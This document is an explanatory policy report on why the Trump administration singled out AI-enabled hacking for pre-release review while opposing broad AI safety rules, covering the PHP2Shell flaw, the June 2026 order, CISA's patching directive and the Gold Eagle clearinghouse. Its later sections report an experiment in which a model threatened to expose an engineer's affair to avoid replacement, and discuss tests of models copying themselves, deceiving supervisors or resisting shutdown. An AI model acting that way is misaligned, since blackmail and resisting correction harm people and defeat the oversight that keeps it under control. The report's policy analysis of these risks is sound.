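# Why Governments Opposed to AI Safety Regulation Still Act on AI-Enabled Hacking

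## AI-enabled hacking and the governments in question

AI-enabled cyber offense is the use of an AI model to find weaknesses in computer systems, write code that exploits them, or carry out an intrusion, whether a person directs the model or it acts alone. Governments associate several dangers with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Besides cyber offense, these dangers include help with making biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot stop or correct.

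The second Trump administration has treated AI-enabled hacking more seriously than other dangers from AI. On its first day in office, in January 2025, it revoked the AI safety order that President Joe Biden had signed in 2023, and its senior officials spent the next year arguing against AI safety regulation. Yet the government kept testing models for hacking ability. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that sets up voluntary government review, before release, only for new models that are skilled at hacking.

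### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

An incident in October 2026 involved a memory-handling mistake in the core code of PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. By common estimates, about 70% of websites use PHP. If a request ran out of its allotted memory at the wrong moment, it could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP might later treat as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) compares this flaw and a second, related one to a hotel that clears a room but forgets to cancel the old key card.

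A weakness of this kind is called a vulnerability. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word for weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. An exploit is a program or technique that uses the weakness to attack a system. The exploit in this case, PHP2Shell, gives an attacker "shell access", the ability to type commands directly into the computer that hosts a website. Jacobson (2026) explains in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* that the attacker can then read the site's data and take full control of the site.

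The PHP project released patched versions, which correct the flaw, on October 21, 2026, but they protect only the servers whose owners install them. Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaw four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Security people call an attack that comes before a fix is available a zero-day attack, because defenders have had zero days to install the fix. NIST's official definition, in *zero day attack*, is narrower and requires a "previously unknown" vulnerability. The PHP case fits that definition only loosely, since PHP's own developers had known about the problem for some time.

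The developers' earlier knowledge of the problem matters for understanding what AI contributed. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a 2024 security audit had already found signs of one of the two flaws. The developers could not agree on a repair because each option threatened to break other software or create new problems, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. Work on a fix stopped and started for months. On July 30, 2026, Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif began investigating PHP with the help of an OpenAI model. Calif reported a working attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The patches followed about ten weeks later.

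So the thing that finally got the flaw repaired was a working attack. This is why people in the field describe the skill as dual-use. Another security company, Wiz, used models from OpenAI and Google to find variants of the flaw, to adapt exploits to different conditions and to check that the patches held. A criminal with the same models could have done the first two jobs and skipped the third. A model too weak to build the attack would have been of little use to Austin, and a model strong enough to help Austin would also help a thief. (Austin's own expertise counted too: he credits his knowledge of PHP's past bugs, and warns that a generic prompt will not make a model find everything.)

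Much therefore depends on who has the capability first and for how long. Even a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. When the software supplier Chainguard released corrected software more than six hours too early, a determined researcher could have found the hole by comparing it with the older version. A few weeks' head start for defenders, which the June 2026 order is meant to provide, is valuable for the same reason. The PHP incident happened four months after that order, so it cannot have influenced Trump's decision to sign it.

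### Two tests for a type of government

A deregulatory national-security government is one that rejects general AI safety rules and treats AI as a matter of state security and rivalry with other states. General AI safety rules are duties on AI developers that cover many kinds of harm at once.

The Biden administration passed one test by taking a security approach to AI, but failed the other because its policy was very general. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), rested partly on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defense, and partly on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. But its eight principles covered safety testing, competition, workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection, privacy, the government's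 own use of AI, and cooperation abroad.

The strictest duties fell on developers of what Biden's order called dual-use foundation models: large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such a risk:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
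- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

Biden told the Commerce Department to make these developers report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior. Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and on a model's ability to copy itself. The duty provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The amount of computing was used as a stand-in for danger. The reporting rules gave the government no power to hold a model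 back.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as the 59th of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, not AI. The revocation is good evidence that the new government wanted its predecessor's policies gone, but almost no evidence of its views on any particular AI risk.

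Trump signed a replacement order three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It named the national security adviser as one of three officials in charge of an AI action plan, due within 180 days. The same three were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, which the agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind. The order does not mention hacking, but it left room for security testing, because work that did not conflict with the policy could continue.

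Later statements leave little doubt that the first test is met. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order targeted American states, which had begun passing their own AI laws. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal framework to override them.

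Even the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by refusing to burden the industry before turning to "new national security considerations". It also bars reading its review provisions as creating mandatory licensing.

The second test, that a government sees AI as a security matter, does not explain why the government gave hacking its own review procedure. Such a government can be expected to worry about hacking, but biological weapons and powerful systems that their operators cannot control are security matters too. Biden's order put all three in one definition.

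### Who does what

Six parts of the US government recur in this history. Most of the duties below come from the June 2026 order.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, judges how good models are at hacking, and its director decides which ones are capable enough for the pre-release review.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the government's civilian networks and helps operators of infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, defend theirs.
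- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cyber policy between agencies and advises the NSA on which models to include.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and testing guidance, and advises on the design of the review.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
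- The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) and administers export controls.

### Five candidate explanations

A full explanation has to account for why hacking remained a legitimate concern for a government hostile to broad AI regulation when the other dangers in Biden's definition did not. It also has to account for why the order came in June 2026, more than sixteen months after the revocation. Agencies that have existed for decades, for instance, may help explain why hacking was singled out, but they cannot alone explain the timing. More than one of the five candidate explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

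Officials may have acted on AI-enabled hacking because the evidence for it improved. A hacking test can have an unusually clear result, because the model either gets into the target machine or does not. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber policy at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, gave a version of this explanation in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, describing the White House's change of position as "an education over the last 19 months". If Kelly is right, policy should follow the test results. This explanation would be less plausible if the government restricted a model for abilities that older and freely available models already had, or if officials did not respond to equally solid results about another danger.

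Governments may act on AI-enabled hacking because they already have the laws and agencies to do so. Breaking into computers was a crime, and defending them was a government job, long before AI models could do either. Officials could therefore respond by giving existing agencies new instructions, without a new regulator or a new law. This explanation would be less convincing if the government had to create substantial new institutions or laws, or stretch powers meant for something else. It would also be less convincing if a danger with equally old laws and agencies, such as biological weapons, got a much weaker response.

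One possible explanation is rivalry with China. A model that can break into foreign networks is useful to the United States but a threat if China has it. However, rivalry is also a reason to leave American companies alone so that they stay ahead. Because rivalry could explain both action and inaction, the explanation needs a more specific prediction, which is that the government will prefer measures that hinder China more than American developers. Evidence against it would include restrictions that slowed American companies while comparable Chinese models stayed available to everyone, or similar policies in countries with no such rivalry.

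**Distance from arguments about catastrophe.** Trump's officials had mocked people who warn of AI disaster. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, on a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear in order to capture regulation. Hacking is a familiar crime, so an official can worry about it without accepting any of those people's arguments. This explanation would be much weaker if officials defended their hacking policy by warning that AI could escape human control. It would also be weaker if the government ignored other familiar harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, because that would show that a problem's distance from catastrophe is not enough to make the government act.

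Another possible explanation is self-interest, whether political or commercial. Reviewing models before release gives officials power over the companies that submit to it. Platformer reports critics' fears that the administration could use such a system to block models whose output it considers "woke", or to press companies for favors. Vance suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Self-interest is easy to allege and hard to rule out because nearly every policy benefits someone. The strongest evidence against it would be officials applying the same limits to friendly and unfriendly companies whose models have similar abilities, even when this hurts the officials' allies.

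## How officials separated demonstrable risks from speculative ones

Three texts from 2025 show which AI dangers the Trump administration was willing to take seriously: a speech by Vice President Vance in February, a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June, and the AI Action Plan in July. These dangers included biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, whereas the June 2026 order has a single trigger, which concerns hacking. For a time, the government planned stricter measures against biological misuse than against hacking.

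### Vance's speech in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). In a passage on energy, he contrasted hand-wringing with building power plants and chip factories. In context, this was a claim about priorities, and he did not argue that the dangers were imaginary.

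He argued that restricting AI now would paralyze a promising technology, and that compliance costs hurt small firms, as he thought the EU's data protection law had shown. He also argued that politicians should ask who benefits when large companies request safety rules, and that governments use rules about "misinformation" to keep adults from opinions they dislike. A person could believe all of this and still think AI very dangerous, because each point concerns the effects of regulation or the motives behind it.

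Vance did acknowledge some dangers. He supported stopping predators who target children online, and distinguished that from policing opinion. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts, "full stop". He warned that countries buying technology from these governments tie themselves to a master that wants to "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". This warning was the closest he came to discussing hacking, and he did not mention AI-written exploits, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control.

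Toward the end he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He added that this did not mean throwing out all concerns about safety, "but focus matters". A sword does nothing until somebody picks it up, so the comparison suggests he had in mind people using AI for harm, as in hacking and weapon-making, rather than AI systems acting against their own users.

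*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomes Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. The rival idea, permissionless innovation, lets developers go ahead unless someone can show a good reason to stop them, which puts the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning. Four months later, Lutnick's department used the word "demonstrable" for AI risks, which implies the same burden.

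### Lutnick's "demonstrable risks"

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been carried out under the "guise" of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". A charitable reading is that Lutnick objected to standards about speech but wanted to keep the ones about security.

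The statement's list of duties is more precise. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. In those tests it would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American models with those of adversaries and check the adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

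The statement does not define "demonstrable", and the words "such as" leave its list of examples open. The phrase identified risks for a testing body to examine but put no duty on any company, so a developer could still release a model that did alarmingly well on a hacking test. The three examples omit radiological and nuclear weapons, which Biden's definition had included, possibly only because CAISI's tests were unclassified and much knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret. The Action Plan restored them seven weeks later.

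In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That seems right for security testing. The center took a "super intelligence" name in late 2026, and its newer web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the sentence about demonstrable risks with the same three examples. Officials therefore kept biological and chemical weapons on the center's list even after the June 2026 order had singled out hacking.

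### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, 2025, warns that the most advanced models could soon create "novel national security risks" (quoted from the plain-text copy in the AGORA policy archive, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. It also gives a reason for testing that Lutnick had not given, which is that because American companies lead, the risks in their models probably preview what hostile governments will soon have. Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage the same day in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

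In June, officials spoke of demonstrable risks, and in July they justified testing by what powerful models "may" be able to do in the "near future." This is sensible, because a government that waits for a successful attack acts too late. But people who warn about loss of control also argue from what models might soon be able to do.

Officials mostly proposed sharing information to counter cyberattacks, although readers might expect the plan's measures to put hacking first. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about AI-related threats, and it would advise companies on fixing AI-specific weaknesses. The plan also encouraged them to use AI for their own defense.

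In July 2025, the White House planned stricter measures against biological misuse than against hacking. Every institution with federal research funding would have to get its synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Officials wanted to enforce this requirement because they considered "voluntary attestation", in which an institution declares that it complies, too weak. The requirement would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers and would barely affect AI developers.

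Officials dropped other concerns. They told NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. They also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had begun under Biden, to see whether any burdened AI innovation.

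Policy still addressed bias, but the term now referred to ideological slant. Under the plan, federal agencies would buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and CAISI would test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Officials also kept addressing deepfakes. Trump had already signed a law against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, and officials now proposed guidance to help courts deal with fabricated evidence.

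| Danger | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Named as a demonstrable risk | Named; model tests and information sharing |
| Biological weapons | Named as a demonstrable risk | Named; model tests and enforceable screening of DNA orders |
| Chemical weapons | Named as a demonstrable risk | Named; model tests |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Absent | Named; model tests |
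| Loss of control | Absent | Absent from the risk passage; research on control |
| Misinformation | Absent; complaint about "censorship" | NIST to delete references |
| Discrimination | Absent | NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Ideological bias | Absent | A condition for federal purchases; tests of Chinese models |
| Deepfakes | Absent | Guidance for courts |

The plan's passage on frontier-model risks omits loss of control, which Biden's definition had included. Elsewhere in the plan, however, officials acknowledged much of what worries people about it. They wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict.

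Officials proposed a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control systems for AI, and robustness against inputs meant to make a model fail. Their stated reason was that military commanders will struggle to use a system they cannot predict where lives are at stake. Officials therefore treated unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI that merited research, but did not list it among the dangers.

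### What each warning has to assume

The difference between the two kinds of warning is easier to see with their premises written out. Someone who warns about AI-enabled hacking has to believe roughly the following:

1. A model can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, or do enough of the work to matter.
2. People who want to break into computers can get hold of such a model.
3. They can use it before defenders have found and patched the same weaknesses.
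4. The damage is clearly worse than it would have been without the model.

A warning about loss of control needs a different set:

1. A model can carry out long tasks by itself, with enough skill and access to do serious harm.
2. Its training has left it with a tendency to do things that its developers did not intend.
3. The developers miss this tendency, or fail to remove it, before the model is in use. It may behave differently when it detects a test.
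4. Once the model acts, people cannot stop it or correct it in time.

Warnings about AI-enabled hacking and about loss of control both start from what a model can do, and the abilities involved overlap. A model would probably need to break into computers to escape its operators' control, so a hacking test also measures part of what loss of control would require.

AI-enabled hacking and loss of control differ most in where the bad intention comes from. With hacking, it comes from criminals and hostile intelligence services, which already exist and whose aims nobody disputes. For loss of control, the intention, or something that works like one, has to arise inside the model, and its developers have to miss it. Those claims depend on how training works and how good tests are, and experts disagree about both.

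Biological and chemical misuse resemble hacking in that a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Warnings about them are harder to establish because turning good advice into a working weapon takes a lot of practical work.

Trump's officials accepted the premise about ability. They wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI in the world, and in the Action Plan they expected AI to get better at cyber offense. They also accepted that developers understand their models poorly. They doubted the rest of the argument, and Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, expressed those doubts most fully.

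In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main point, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that no single model had come to dominate. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, which spread power around. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, sums up his position as a belief that humans are still in control.

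Sacks's claim is a reasonably good answer to the fear that a single system will race so far ahead that nobody can check it, but it does little to address the fear that several companies will train their models in similar ways and all end up with the same fault. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which makes his claim more a description of the summer of 2025 than a rebuttal.

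On April 10, 2026, Sacks criticized a 2025 Anthropic experiment on *All-In*, a podcast he hosts with other technology investors. Anthropic had placed a model in a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Sacks objected that the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get the result they wanted, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). He said that equally capable open models had since spread and that he knew of no blackmail "in the wild".

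The complaint about 200 attempts is weaker than it sounds. Security testers also try many attacks on a target and report the one that works, and the vulnerability is real even if the earlier attempts failed. But the comparison also supports Sacks, because attackers will keep trying until they find a vulnerability, whereas hardly anyone is trying to get an AI office assistant to blackmail them. Showing that an attack is possible is therefore enough to establish a hacking risk, but the risk from a model's own misbehavior depends heavily on how often it happens in ordinary use, which a test built to provoke the behavior cannot measure.

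His point about the missing real cases is fair, because a year of wide use should have produced some if blackmail were a likely result of using models of that kind. But the warning mainly concerns stronger models with more freedom to act, so the lack of cases with weaker ones is limited comfort.

### The charge of selling fear

Officials also criticized the people who gave the warnings. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer.

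In November 2025 Sacks, who had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", argued that rich donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts rogue AI among the great threats to humanity. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

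The concentration of money is worth knowing about, especially for a politician who hears the same warning from a dozen organizations and assumes they are independent. But it does not establish what Sacks wanted it to, because two countries can differ in a poll for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires discuss. If he is right, the public's main worries are not the ones the donors funded.

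Adelstein also pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Sacks, a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley, had interests of his own. Vance's advice to ask who benefits applies to people who oppose rules as well as those who ask for them.

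In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, saying it could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On *All-In*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called this "mostly theater". He recalled 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months because of fears about spam and misinformation. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI then. GPT-2 was tiny by 2026 standards, and Palihapitiya thought the alarm looked silly.

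Sacks said Anthropic had a proven pattern of using fear to market new products, though he allowed that it might be sincere. But he took the cyber warning more seriously. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, quote him as saying that it was "more on the real side" and that people should "take this seriously". He expected Chinese open models to catch up in about six months, and urged every company with a large body of code to use that time to find and patch bugs. If they did, he thought, there would be no doomsday. He also allowed that the fear might prove useful if it got people to act.

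Sacks's concession carries some weight because he had little reason to do Anthropic a favor. He was one of the company's best-known critics, and the administration was fighting it in court over a contract dispute with the Pentagon. But Boak and O'Brien already describe him as the former czar, so he was not announcing government policy.

Sacks said the warning "just makes sense" because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, then at finding vulnerabilities, and then at combining several of them into an exploit. He relied on this inference rather than on a test result. He believed the warning because each step was easy to follow and the reasoning started from something he had already seen models do.

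The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales, tested the model and called it a "step up" from its predecessors. That is better evidence against the charge of theater than anything said on the podcast. The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to distrust people who have raised a false alarm before, but it doesn't show what a different model can do seven years later.

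Even people who fully accepted the danger of AI-enabled hacking could reject regulation. Brad Gerstner, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told his co-hosts that Anthropic had acted responsibly without needing government direction. He took this as proof that companies could handle the problem in coordination with officials, without imposed rules. A deregulatory government could likewise believe the risk was real and still leave it to the companies.

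Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing when he appeared on the Core Memory podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and has long made frightening statements about AI himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and Amodei both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He may still be right about Anthropic, but his own warnings make it awkward for him to argue that such warnings are a sales technique.

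Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within months. He expected Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match it a year to a year and a half after that. This was less flattering to Mythos than the charge of salesmanship implies, since a company promoting its product would normally claim a longer lead. Even so, a company can sincerely give a true warning and also make money from it.

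### How well the word fits

"Demonstrable" could mean that a harm has already happened, or that a tester can show under controlled conditions that a model can cause it. In July 2025 officials wrote that the risks may arise in the near future, so they cannot have meant the first. The second meaning fits some of the risks much better than others.

Testing suits hacking best, because a tester can let the model do almost exactly what a criminal would do, but against a copy of a real system, where it hurts no one. Some uncertainty remains, since the copy may have weaker defenses than a real company and nobody monitoring it. The British institute's finding about Mythos, for example, covered only systems with a "weak security posture".

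A tester assessing the risk of biological weapons has to stop much earlier. She can check whether a model gives correct advice about laboratory problems, or whether it helps beginners with a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, but she cannot let them grow the pathogen. The evidence is therefore indirect, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the model would help someone who still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. In the Action Plan, officials wrote only that AI "could" open new routes to harmful pathogens, but they still put biosecurity on the list and proposed enforceable rules.

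Chemical weapons raise similar problems. Everyone accepts that they work and that some people would use them. Testers have to establish how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn and do, and they have to do this without anyone making the weapon.

Testers can demonstrate only parts of a loss of control. In a staged setting, they can find out whether a model is able to copy itself, deceive its supervisors or resist being switched off. Nobody can safely stage the whole event, because a successful demonstration would mean they had lost control. These tests also leave open whether a model would behave this way without a researcher's prodding, so officials were right to see a gap in the evidence.

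The gap between "demonstrable" and "speculative" risks is smaller than those labels imply, however. Neither loss of control nor biological misuse has been fully demonstrated, because nobody can safely carry out such a demonstration. Sacks wanted real-life cases of blackmail before he would believe in it, but officials set no such condition for biological or chemical misuse. Ranked by strength of evidence alone, hacking comes first, biological and chemical weapons come next, and loss of control comes last. In June 2025, officials drew their line between the weapons and loss of control, though they could have drawn it just below hacking.

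The concerns that officials dropped are harder to explain by a rule about evidence. Discrimination is easy to demonstrate, since a tester can give a hiring program two applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. Vance himself gave an example of bias in Paris when he mocked image generators for depicting George Washington as black, and officials thought political slant measurable enough to order tests of Chinese models for it. Ordinary discrimination would have met a standard of demonstrability, but officials excluded it because they disliked the policies built on it.

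Politics seems to have determined which kinds of harm officials would consider at all. Each example on Lutnick's list involves a hostile person and a threat to national security, the kind of danger Vance compared to a sword. The evidence for loss of control was weaker, and the people who warned about it belonged to a movement that Sacks considered a fraud on the public. Both were reasons to exclude it in 2025, so it is impossible to tell from that year's documents which mattered more. The two reasons could be separated only if good evidence of loss of control emerged and officials still ignored it.

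Officials openly accepted warnings about engineered pandemics, which would be among the worst possible disasters, but they resisted warnings about catastrophes that no person set out to cause. The distinction weakens the idea that hacking won favor simply because it was remote from talk of disaster. It also doesn't explain why hacking alone triggered the review procedure of June 2026, since biological and chemical weapons had an equally good claim to review by the standard officials applied in 2025.

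## Why hacking fitted existing agencies and laws

The government may have focused on hacking because it already had the laws and agencies to deal with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads the June 2026 order this way. It says the administration is governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and government purchasing, using agencies that already handle those subjects.

The argument that hacking fitted existing institutions is easiest to check against sections 2 and 4 of the order, where Trump assigned jobs to particular officials. Section 3 sets up the review of models before release. Section 5 limits all of this to what existing law allows and the money Congress provides, according to the Federal Register.

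### Cyber policy before the order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, but he kept Biden's last cybersecurity order in force and amended it in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306. He removed many of its provisions and told the military, homeland security and intelligence agencies to manage flaws in AI software through the processes they already used for other vulnerabilities. That instruction was about protecting AI systems from attack, not stopping attacks that use AI, but it too added AI to existing government procedures.

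In March 2026 the White House published a national cyber strategy. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes its promise to "swiftly implement AI-enabled cyber tools" against attackers. The government could build on existing cybersecurity requirements for critical infrastructure, but CSIS describes these as fragmented and struggling to keep pace with technology.

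### The jobs Trump assigned

| Job | Official or body in charge | Existing power or program | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Its role in setting security rules for intelligence, weapons and classified systems | 30 days |
| Defend military systems | Secretary of War | Authority over the department's own networks | 30 days |
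| Issue directives to civilian agencies | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Binding operational directives, under a federal information-security law | 30 days |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Secretary of the Treasury | Voluntary cooperation, which needs no special power | 30 days |
| Look for grant money | Office of Management and Budget | Existing grant programs | 30 days |
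| Hire cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | The US Tech Force hiring program | 60 days |
| Prosecute hackers who use AI | Attorney general | Existing criminal law | None |

The tasks concerning national security and military systems are weak evidence for any conclusion. Trump told the officials in charge to take "appropriate and expeditious action" without naming a specific measure, and a president can always tell a department to protect its own computers.

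The instruction to CISA had stronger support in existing law and practice. The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency" and gives the Department of Homeland Security the power to issue one. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined the five directives in force at the end of 2018 and found that they had often strengthened federal cybersecurity.

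CISA issued a new directive eight days after Trump signed the order. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on systems that lack it. The directive updates two older ones. Agencies now have to ask four questions about each vulnerability:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Are attackers already using the flaw?
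- Could they fully automate the attack?
- Would it give them control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix was installed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA studied, about 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA had discussed the new time limits with several agencies beforehand, so the work was probably well advanced before Trump signed anything.

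A three-day deadline for fixing flaws is ambitious. According to a Verizon report cited by CISA officials, in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list for CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

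The directive binds only federal agencies, so a hospital or an AI developer can ignore it. But it affects some private companies indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, made its vulnerability rules mandatory by December 7, 2026, to match the directive. Cloud companies that want federal customers will have to follow those rules.

The funding and hiring tasks are modest. Trump asked only whether existing programs had money to redirect, though the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes this as establishing a grant program for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The hiring task expands an existing program.

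### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is the closest these sections come to creating a new institution. The White House (2026) launched it on July 14 and stressed that it used the government's "existing authorities and resources".

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes how the initiative is meant to work. AI companies, or other companies using their models, search software for vulnerabilities. The software's makers write patches, and the operators of critical infrastructure install them. Officials coordinate the search so that teams do not scan the same code, and decide which patches are most urgent. Ideally, operators install the patches before attackers learn of the vulnerabilities.

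Much of this routine is old. Engineers already recorded software flaws in the CVE system, a shared numbered list, and in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. In 2021, when hackers attacked Log4j, a logging tool built into many other programs, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the main addition is a platform for reporting flaws found by AI, which White House officials developed with a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

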